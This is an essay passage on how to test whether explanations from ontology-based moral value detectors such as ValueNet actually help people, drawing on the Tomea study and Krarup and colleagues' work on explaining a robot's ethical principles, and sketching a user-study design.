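An ontology that doesn't improve accuracy might still be useful if it helps people understand a system's labels. Asprino and colleagues call the ValueNet detector "fully explainable" because it records what triggered each label, but they report no tests with users. Measuring how well people understand and can use explanations is an open challenge, according to the 2023 review *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*.

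Researchers have run user studies on related systems. *What does a text classifier learn about morality* (2023) presents Tomea, a method that lists the words a trained classifier relies on most for each moral concept and compares these lists across topics. Crowdworkers judged whether the comparisons fitted their intuitions, and their level of agreement was consistent across the topics. This shows how plausible the results seem to people, but not whether they are faithful to the classifier, since a faithful explanation of a badly trained classifier ought to seem strange.

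In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether explanations help people understand a robot's moral reasoning. Their system judges a robot's plans by one of three principles: avoid bad actions, produce the best outcome, or cause no harm. Some of its explanations give reasons why a plan is or isn't permissible, while others compare the plan with an alternative, such as impressing someone by buying her flowers instead of staging a robbery. In a user study, both kinds helped, and comparisons were more effective in some circumstances.

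Krarup and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reasons. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is sufficient to make it impermissible, so removing only one doesn't fix the plan. The same applies to triggers. In De Giorgis's sentence about defending democracy, "protest" triggers Subversion through both WordNet and VerbNet. A user who saw only the WordNet trigger and deleted it would be puzzled that the label remained.

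A similar study of ValueNet could divide people into three groups. One would see only the detector's labels, another would also see the real triggers, and the third would see the labels with other words from the sentence presented as triggers. Everyone would then predict the detector's labels for new sentences, including some that it gets wrong, such as "The dog won't hurt you". If the real triggers help, people who saw them should be more likely to predict the label Harm for that sentence, because they would have noticed that the detector ignores negation. Researchers could also ask people to find the entry responsible for a wrong label, then check whether changing it fixes that label without making others wrong.

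Asking people how much they trust the system would not be enough. Suppose that people without explanations accept 70% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones, while people with explanations accept 90% and 80%. The explanations make people more trusting but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, so they accept a third more of the detector's mistakes.
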